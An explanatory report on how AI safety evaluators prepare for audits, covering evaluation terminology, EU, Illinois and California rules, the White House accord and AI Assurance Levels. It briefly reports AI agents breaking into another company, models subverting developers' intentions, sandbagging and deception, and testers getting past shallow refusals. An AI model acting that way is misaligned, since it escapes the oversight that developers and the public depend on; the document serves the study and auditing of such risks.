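# Audit readiness for AI safety evaluators, and common standards for biological-risk evaluations

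## What evaluators do and what it means to be ready for an audit

AI safety evaluators are organisations that test AI models for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. Governments, insurers and customers increasingly want to rely on the same results, but they did not observe the tests. An evaluator is ready for an audit when it has in place what these groups, or an auditor acting for them, need to check its work.

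Developers run evaluations through in-house teams. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers adding a separate internal team to give assurance about, among other things, dangerous capabilities and the validity of the evaluations. Outside the developers, non-profits do some of the best-known work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far models can work on their own, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. Companies do this work too, including Irregular, which assessed the cybersecurity skills of OpenAI's model GPT-5, and the consulting firm Accenture, which began a partnership with the developer Anthropic in September 2026. Britain and the United States have government institutes, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI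 Auditing*, report that the two institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then addressed. University groups also design tests. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field comes to a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Demand for independent evaluators rose sharply in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that urges every company with frontier models (the most capable ones) to do the same. Six companies pledged in a White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, said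 the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also place outside evaluators in developers' laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Rules for this work have developed more slowly than demand. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's programme much narrower than its promise, and the company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

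### Evaluation, assessment, audit, certification, accreditation

The field has several words for checking things, and writers often use the same word for two different kinds of check. Suppose a developer called Alder wants to release a model, Alder-3. A small non-profit, Brookside, gives the model 200 questions about why a piece of laboratory work might have failed and counts how often its answers match a specialist's. Brookside is running an evaluation, which is a specific test that produces a specific measurement.

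Brookside then considers the score alongside other information, such as how the model did on Alder's own tests, what three biologists thought of its advice and what a beginner would still lack. It concludes that Alder-3 would give a beginner a little help, and this wider judgement is called an assessment.

An audit begins with a claim. Alder has told the public that it tested Alder-3 as its safety policy requires, and that the model stayed below the level of biological ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. An outside firm, Pell & Marsh, checks this claim against the policy by reading non-public test logs and internal memos and interviewing staff, then reports whether the evidence supports it. The firm needs a stated criterion to reach more than an impression, and it can't verify Alder's public statements without the non-public evidence.

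A certification body examines Alder's testing process against a published standard and formally states that the process conforms, usually for a fixed scope and period. A customer can then rely on the certificate without reading the file. Accreditation applies to the checkers rather than to Alder. An authorised body assesses Brookside, or the body that issued the certificate, and formally recognises it as competent to do a defined kind of testing, inspection or certification. Brookside might be accredited for biology tests but not for cybersecurity.

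In practice, the last two steps barely exist for frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, says accreditation standards for assessors are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

Published papers also use these terms more loosely than the example does. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations behind them, and "assessment" for both evaluation and verification, which means confirming a specific claim. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" for a formalised evaluation of a model, so Brookside's 200-question evaluation would count as an audit. The narrower senses serve evaluators better because an auditor's job is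 to examine the score, and if an evaluator calls its own score an audit, nobody is left to examine it.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on specified tasks, either on its own or with tools and instructions. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, however harmful, because when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it.

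A safeguard evaluation tests whether the controls around a model prevent or limit harmful help. These controls include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. Testers act as attackers and try to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum says these tests often find that refusals learned in training are shallow and that users can still draw out the harmful ability. A model can therefore look safe in ordinary use but have an alarming capability score. OpenAI had its biology and cybersecurity testers try models both with and without safeguards.

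An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Quizzing the model cannot show this difference directly. Uplift studies need volunteers, supervision and time, so developers also ask experts for their opinion. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. No novices took part, so the exercise provided informed opinion about uplift but could not measure it.

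A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they now face. It determines which tests are worth running. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers of an AI model with few users concentrate on sophisticated adversaries who would invest real effort, while testers of a widely available model must also consider what an unskilled user could achieve through persistence. If Alder worries about a lone beginner, Brookside's questions about failed laboratory work may be well chosen, because beginners get stuck on such failures. Alder would learn much less from those questions about the risk from a well-staffed laboratory.

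A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The Frontier Model Forum sets out a two-stage process in which a developer first assesses whether a model crosses a threshold and, if it does, then assesses the safeguards and the remaining risk. When preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked whether a malicious actor could train it further to reach the "High" level for biology or cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

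### Why developers bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for third-party assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outside assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the tests, review whether they are designed to measure what the developer says they measure, or check the whole chain of reasoning from the results to the safety claim. Rerunning the tests often reveals coding errors or scores that change when the prompt is slightly reworded. But it requires a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which assessors often cannot get. A review of the design cannot catch faults that appear only when the tests run, and a review of the reasoning depends on documents that describe what the developer intended more than what it did.

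The gpt-oss release shows why a developer might still choose review. To estimate the worst a malicious actor could do with the model, OpenAI had to train it further at large scale, and few groups outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for that. OpenAI therefore shared its methods and results with outside assessors for several weeks, changed the training process in response to some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for rejecting others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more recent case of confirmation, in which Transluce staff spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

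Robustness means testing the same safety claim by a different method. The assessor runs its own tests or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. If METR and the developer reach the same conclusion by different methods, that is stronger evidence than two runs of one test. The weak point is a shortage of experts who combine knowledge of a risk domain with skill in elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, settings and computing budget. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges both this shortage and the uneven quality of outside methods.

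In supplementation, an evaluator provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design biology tests for Alder's internal use. This can improve the tests considerably, but it provides little independent evidence because no one is checking Alder's work. The specialist is also poorly placed to judge those tests in a later audit.

All three purposes describe what developers want from outsiders, as expected from an industry body, and the Forum excludes wider auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope. An evaluator preparing for audits also needs to know what its role in them will be.

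### Three positions in an audit

An evaluator can supply evidence for an audit, conduct the audit, or be audited itself. The first two roles correspond to a distinction drawn by Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, between generating facts about a system and analysing existing evidence. METR and the British institute generate facts when they test for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. One organisation may therefore hold different roles in the same year, and each role makes different demands on it.

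An evaluator's results can themselves be evidence in an audit. Suppose Brookside tested Alder-3 in March, and in September Pell & Marsh, an auditor Brookside may never have heard of, finds the score in Alder's files. The auditor will want to know which version of the model Brookside tested, whether the safeguards were on, what prompts, tools and settings it used, who marked the answers, and what went wrong during the test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that providers and deployers of AI systems keep "audit-ready evidence", including versions, configurations, evaluation settings and incidents. Most of that list also applies to evaluators. Evaluators need to record these details long before anyone announces an audit, because by September Alder may have withdrawn the version Brookside tested.

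An evaluator acting as an auditor needs a claim to check, access to the developer's internal evidence, and freedom to publish unwelcome findings. Apollo Research has taken on a role close to this at OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six has four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

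Apollo will run its own tests as well as examine OpenAI's evidence, but people disagree about whether one body should do both. Brundage and colleagues include both in their definition of a frontier AI audit. Buck finds the combination odd because the skills differ and because he thinks most of the facts that matter to a risk analysis will have to come from the company anyway. His point is strong for a small evaluator, because a record of good biology tests doesn't prove that its staff can judge a company's decision-making. However, an auditor that can't run tests must trust the developer's numbers exactly where a sceptic would want a second measurement. Hiring a separate body to do the testing, as Brundage and colleagues allow, addresses both concerns but requires more coordination.

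In the remaining position, someone else examines the evaluator. This might be an accreditation body, or a developer deciding whether Brookside can safely handle an unprotected model. The examiner cares less about the score for Alder-3 than about who pays Brookside, who its staff are, and whether it follows the same procedure each time. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) gives a reason for this scrutiny. The researchers examined their own checks of five safety benchmarks on two models and identified five kinds of fault in the test pipeline that can produce an unsupported conclusion without showing in the published numbers. When they applied a six-point screen, none of their results qualified as confirmation. The case study is small, and they present their list of faults as only a start. But they found these faults because they had access to the pipeline, which a reader of the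 published figures would not have.

### A working definition of readiness

The field has not settled on a definition of audit readiness for evaluators. Software vendors define it for their own customers. Collibra's *AI audit readiness* describes it as having the evidence an auditor will request in place before the audit begins, starting with a complete inventory of the company's AI. Prefactor's *Audit Readiness* gives a similar account built around governance controls. Both definitions suit companies that use AI systems better than evaluators, which produce findings about other organisations' models. A provisional definition is that an evaluator is ready for an audit when an outsider can check from its records who did the work, on what system, by what procedure, and whether the conclusion follows. An evaluator that meets this standard can still be wrong, but the outsider would be able to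 find the mistake.

Readiness in this sense consists of criteria, independence and competence, access and security, records, and reports. Criteria are set beforehand and used to judge the work. Brookside's test needs a written plan that defines what a given score will count as, while an auditor works from a policy, law or standard. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* advises auditors to start from a clearly defined claim rather than from whichever test is available. Evaluators who did the same would avoid many arguments afterwards.

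Independence and competence are qualities of the evaluators themselves. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should understand how evaluations go wrong. Independence matters most for auditors, because their job is to provide a judgement. A test result from an evaluator with commercial ties can still be useful if the evaluator discloses them and someone else can rerun the test.

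The more access an evaluator has to a model or a company, the more damage a leak would do. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show, before they receive any sensitive material, that they can protect it.

Records let another specialist reconstruct the work, but many more people will read only the report. If Brookside writes that Alder-3 gives a beginner little help, those readers need to be able to tell that Brookside measured the answers to 200 questions and inferred from them how much help a beginner would get.

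## What laws, agreements and assurance levels ask of an audit

Pell & Marsh audited Alder against Alder's own safety policy. Since 2025, legislators, regulators and the companies have added other criteria. Six instruments matter most to evaluators: a European code of practice, two California laws, an Illinois law, a White House accord and a bill in Congress. The European code gives the most detail on how to test a model. The state laws deal mainly with who may audit, what the auditor may see and what the report must contain, so an evaluator working under them still has to find technical criteria elsewhere.

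### The European code

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers one way to meet some of these duties. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The Act is binding, so a developer that declines to sign the Code must show compliance another way.

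Appendix 3 of the chapter sets three scientific criteria for evaluations: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test as the evaluator ran it. If Brookside's marking script rejected correct answers because of their punctuation, the score for Alder-3 would be too low and would lack internal validity. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Brookside would need an argument, preferably with data, that doing well on 200 written questions is related to helping a beginner with laboratory work. Reproducibility means that another team with the same model, prompts, code and settings would get a consistent result.

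These criteria can conflict. A fixed set of questions is easy to rerun but far from real laboratory work, while a month-long study with volunteers is closer to real use but much harder to repeat. It is therefore better for an evaluator to state which criterion a test serves than to claim that it serves all of them equally.

METR (2025) lists the same criteria in a safety framework annotated against the Code. The framework also sets points during development that trigger either a light or a full evaluation. It requires elicitation strong enough not to underestimate the model, open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted, and safety margins. An evaluator that wants to work for a signatory should expect questions on each of these requirements, and using the default prompt will not be adequate elicitation.

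Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations, with two exemptions, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer may go without external evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, a comparison that rests partly on benchmark scores, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. With a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, a developer could plausibly be unable to find one. Brookside would need proof of its expertise ready before Alder starts looking, because Alder's search may be short.

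The Code requires a company to have outside evaluators test its model, but it does not ask them to certify that the company has kept all its promises.

### Illinois

Illinois comes closer to requiring an audit in the full sense. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes Senate Bill 315 as the first US law to require yearly compliance audits by an independent third party. The bill, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets those conditions, whichever is later.

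The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that requires it to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and report on each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act lists expert-level help in making a biological weapon as one way a model could contribute to such harm.

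The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, but the legislature did not specify how high they should be. If Alder set its biological threshold very high and then followed its framework exactly, Pell & Marsh could truthfully report compliance without saying whether the threshold was sensible. The audit would still be useful, because companies do depart from their own policies, but it would cover less than most readers expect.

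The Illinois General Assembly was more specific about the auditor, requiring the firm to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show that it is competent, including through experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring such experts, and a small evaluator like Brookside might work as its subcontractor.

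The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. In return, the company may require the auditor to read documents on the premises and may forbid it to copy them or take notes. An auditor that leaves without copies needs another way to show, a year later, which documents it relied on.

The auditor must state in its report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and the kinds of information they reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted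 copy. It must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

This law also affects evaluators that never audit anyone. When large developers release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. If Alder writes that Brookside tested Alder-3 independently, the auditor has a reason to ask what Brookside agreed to do, what it found and what it told Alder. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Brookside therefore has reason to keep a copy of its original wording, in case Alder's public summary is more favourable than what Brookside wrote.

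A developer may eventually be able to comply with Illinois law by following a federal rule. The responsible state agency can designate a federal rule for this purpose only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### California

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two connected laws in September 2026. The first, CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing a model's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so.

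An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking into account failings such as poor documentation, misleading statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. After its first year, a designated organisation must report annually on its standards, its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

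The law explicitly states that developers do not have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit to operate in the state. Earlier drafts gave them a strong incentive to do so anyway. One made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit performed under an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive.

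Legislators also dropped a plan to publish standards for AI systems, which evaluators might have found more useful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the June draft, under which a new state commission would have published a "minimum compliance standard" defining what a system needed to meet state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. The final version directs the agency to consider existing standards when it writes criteria for auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to write equivalent standards for the systems they examine.

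The second law creates a public registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Brookside's 200 questions measure what a model can do, so on a plain reading they aren't covered. A check on whether Alder followed the safety framework that California already requires it to publish probably would be. Evaluators that do both kinds of work will need to know which kind each contract involves.

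To register, an auditor must file an operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency will put registration details on its website, so competitors and critics can read those claims. Each audit report must include the scope, the results with supporting documents, suggested remedies where appropriate, and the limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, which gives accounting firms an advantage over laboratories that have never had to write an attestation.

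Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. The group's recommendations are due in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

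On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to the National Law Review, it describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company fixes any problems they reveal.

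The phrase "auditor or evaluator" does not distinguish between two jobs, but the task is fairly clear. The outside reviewer has to judge whether the controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended. A model's score on a biology test would not show this. The reviewer would need evidence from safeguard evaluations, and probably from incident records, that the company notices dangerous behaviour and acts on it.

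The accord creates no legal duty, names no agency to supervise it and carries no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

The FRONTIER Act would write testing requirements into federal law. In October 2026 Jefferson Public Radio reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called for a committee vote. Evaluators have no duties under the bill until Congress passes it, and its terms could still change considerably. Nearly 30 countries support an international statement in favour of independent evaluations, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that an international framework can come before an American one.

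| Instrument | Who comes under examination | Who examines | Against what | From when | What an evaluator must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Signatories with models that carry systemic risk | Qualified independent external evaluators, with two exemptions | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | Published July 2025; the Act's duties apply from August 2025 | Expertise, strong elicitation, and evidence for each scientific criterion |
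| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek designation; no developer has to take part | Government Operations Agency | Criteria the agency has still to write | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Methods, technical staff, independence, documentation, cybersecurity |
| California AB 1405 | Companies that commission a covered audit | Registered AI auditors | State law, using recognised industry standards where they exist | 1 January 2029 | A public operating procedure, stated limitations, ten years of records |
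| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Independent and competent third party | The Act's own section on frameworks, reports and truthful statements | 1 January 2028 at the earliest | Audit competence, access to frontier-safety expertise, a signed report with its method |
| White House accord | Signatory companies, voluntarily | External auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | Whether controls and monitoring work as intended | Signed 29 September 2026 | Evidence about safeguards and detection |
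| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of frontier models | Outside evaluators | Testing requirements in the bill | Not law | Nothing yet |

### Where "adequate" has no definition

None of these instruments specifies how much work an adequate audit requires. Illinois invokes "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase with a settled meaning for company accounts but not yet for the safety of frontier models. The definitions at the front of the Act cover neither that phrase nor "substantially complied". AB 1405 requires widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that they may not be. SB 813 concerns the quality of the organisation, but a good organisation can still do a superficial audit if the client pays for only two weeks. The National Law Review points out that the White House accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications,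 independence or methods, or on what they publish.

The European criteria are the most useful technically, but they apply only to individual evaluations. Brookside's test could satisfy all of them while Alder ran a riskier, untested model internally.

Suppose two honest firms audit Alder in the same month under the Illinois law. One reads the framework, interviews five managers and checks that the right people signed the release form. The other reruns some of Alder's biology tests and finds that the settings in the report differ from those in the logs. The first firm may report substantial compliance and the second a material deviation. Illinois requires each firm to describe its method, so a careful reader could see why they disagreed, but most readers would compare only the conclusions.

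### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues address this gap with AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit can support. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor's findings are true of what it examined but not of the company as a whole. For example, the public model may be well protected while an internal version is not, or someone may loosen a filter the week after the test. Each higher level rules out more of these errors but requires more resources.

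The people who proposed the scale want more auditing. One of them, Miles Brundage, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI developers. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits. Still, the paper plainly states what each level would miss.

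At **AAL-1**, which provides limited assurance, the auditor examines one AI system over a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has access to several versions of the model through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to it), can turn the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs on or off, and sees a limited set of internal documents. The auditor also runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, makes some attempts to bypass the safeguards, and interviews key staff. This can reveal capabilities that standard methods bring out, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between a policy and its supporting documents. It cannot reveal capabilities that require sophisticated elicitation, practices that differ from the paperwork, or anything the company deliberately hides.

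In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They acknowledged that some other professions would not count such limited work as an audit. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, with very high uncertainty.

An **AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audit covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices, and lasts months or longer. The auditor gets partial access to the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and details of past incidents. The auditor reads the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and interviews staff in several departments. The auditor also reruns a sample of the developer's own evaluations, looks for sandbagging (a model performing below its real ability during a test), and checks that the model examined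 is the one the public uses.

At AAL-2, an auditor could catch negligence, selective reporting of favourable results, and departures from policy in the areas it examined. It would still miss problems in areas it did not sample, hidden training runs, and sophisticated fraud. An audit might cost $1 million or more. The January paper recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and estimated that it could be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in common methods and in protecting confidential material.

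At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the audit covers everything the company does by default, and the lead auditor stays for several years. The auditor has full access to the models, the training data and relevant internal communications, may question anyone relevant, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Automated monitoring tracks changes to the models between reviews. The auditor would find most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs, if the records of computing power were good enough. The auditor could still miss a very sophisticated deception in which someone had compromised the monitoring itself or several parties had colluded.

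**AAL-4** provides very high assurance. Auditors verify continuously and assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several separate teams inspect buildings and computing hardware without notice, examine tamper-evident logs, and destroy samples of hardware to check for alterations. They could detect selective disclosure and even fairly small hidden training runs, but could not promise to catch a completely new method of evasion or an undiscovered flaw in well-studied cryptography. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" and says it could support an agreement between the United States and China.

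AAL-3 and AAL-4 would each cost several million dollars a year. The January paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. It said that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but labelled both dates uncertain.

Programmes that began in the autumn of 2026 have gone somewhat beyond the practice the paper described. Apollo Research's four-month assessment at OpenAI matches AAL-2 in length, and its staff see internal evidence. But Apollo is assessing four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover governance, past incidents and how the company makes decisions. The Illinois audit, by contrast, requires an assessment of internal controls but does not expressly require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could meet the law with only documents and interviews,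 and its report would then support much less confidence about a model's biological abilities than its official status suggests.

The scale is useful to evaluators because it helps them state the limits of their work. Brookside could say that it tested Alder-3 for three weeks through an API and relied on Alder's own account of how the model was trained. A reader would then know that the work reached AAL-1 at most, and would not take it as a verdict on the company.

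### Whether the law should require audits

Supporters of independent audits disagree about whether to make them compulsory. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. That can make it harder for an assessor to get the cooperation needed for deeper changes. A company that chose to be audited might show the auditor an awkward problem and ask for advice, but one audited only because the law requires it has little reason to volunteer anything.

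Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator whom the station credits with work on both of the state's auditor laws, worries more about voluntary testing, because a company can test its models to reassure the public without much wish to find problems. Evaluators have also told her that they are careful about what they say because they want the company to give them access again. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is done for show.

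Both descriptions are plausible, but neither is backed by data on how often the problem occurs. The harm from minimal compliance also depends on what the minimum is. Under the Illinois law, a developer that does as little as possible still gets a signed report on whether it followed its own framework. Anthropic has proposed a more demanding minimum. In 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company argued that the field should learn by trial what an outside testing regime ought to contain. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail, similar to aviation regulation. Under the company's accompanying proposal, the evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating whether the analysis was rigorous,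 whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the conclusions. A developer could still be unhelpful under that rule, but the evaluator would have to give an opinion publicly on the risk itself.

Brundage expects buyers and insurers to create some of the pressure for audits, even without a law. According to The Decoder, he thinks large customers might require an audit before relying on a model, and insurers might require one before writing a policy. This would give developers a commercial reason to take part, but an insurer that asks only whether an audit took place would encourage them to choose the cheapest one.

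Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. That would help under either system, because a superficial audit is easier to detect when other specialists can read it. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted report. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited.

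## Independence, competence and accreditation of evaluators

An evaluator makes many judgement calls that never appear in a score. Brookside has to decide how many ways of prompting Alder-3 to try, whether a half-right answer counts, and whether the result amounts to "a little help" or "some help" for a beginner. Honest people could differ on each of these. But if Brookside depends on Alder, it has a reason to favour Alder every time, and its report can be too favourable even if every sentence in it is true. Independence removes that reason, or at least lets readers see it. An independent evaluator can still run a bad test, so it also has to show that its staff are competent.

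### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

Many evaluators are small, and one large developer can supply much of their income. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that some of the people who can do this work used to work for AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie say research on financial auditing shows that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, from which it also earned millions in consulting fees.

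An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as much as for money. If it wants to test an unreleased model, it can get that model only from the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that developers decide who sees their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This explains why evaluators told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they are careful about what they say. An evaluator that is funded by charitable grants and takes no money from Alder has the same reason to be careful if it hopes to test Alder-4.

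A developer can also influence a report by controlling what the evaluator may publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, at least one contract between a developer and an evaluator bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Even a reasonable-sounding restriction like this can be a problem, because the details a company wants to protect are often the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. Suppose Brookside finds that Alder's filter misses a certain kind of request. If Alder treats the filter's design as a trade secret, Brookside may be able to publish only that it "found some weaknesses".

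The client may help choose the standard. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that she works with the client "a hundred percent of the time" to define what "good" means, because clear standards don't exist. Clients know their products, so this can produce a better test, but it also gives them a say in the pass mark. Brookside can limit that risk by settling the criteria before it sees any results and recording who proposed each one.

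### What reduces the dependence

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that evaluators should, at a minimum, signal any potential conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory and add cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but someone who learns that Alder provides 40% of Brookside's income still can't work out how far to adjust the score.

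Control over the text matters more, and evaluators and developers argued about it throughout the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

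The power to comment on a report is very different from the power to approve it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, which protects them from careless evaluators, but a company that can withhold approval can also block a report that contains no errors. Anthropic's policy also gives the least freedom to new evaluators, who have the least reputation to bargain with.

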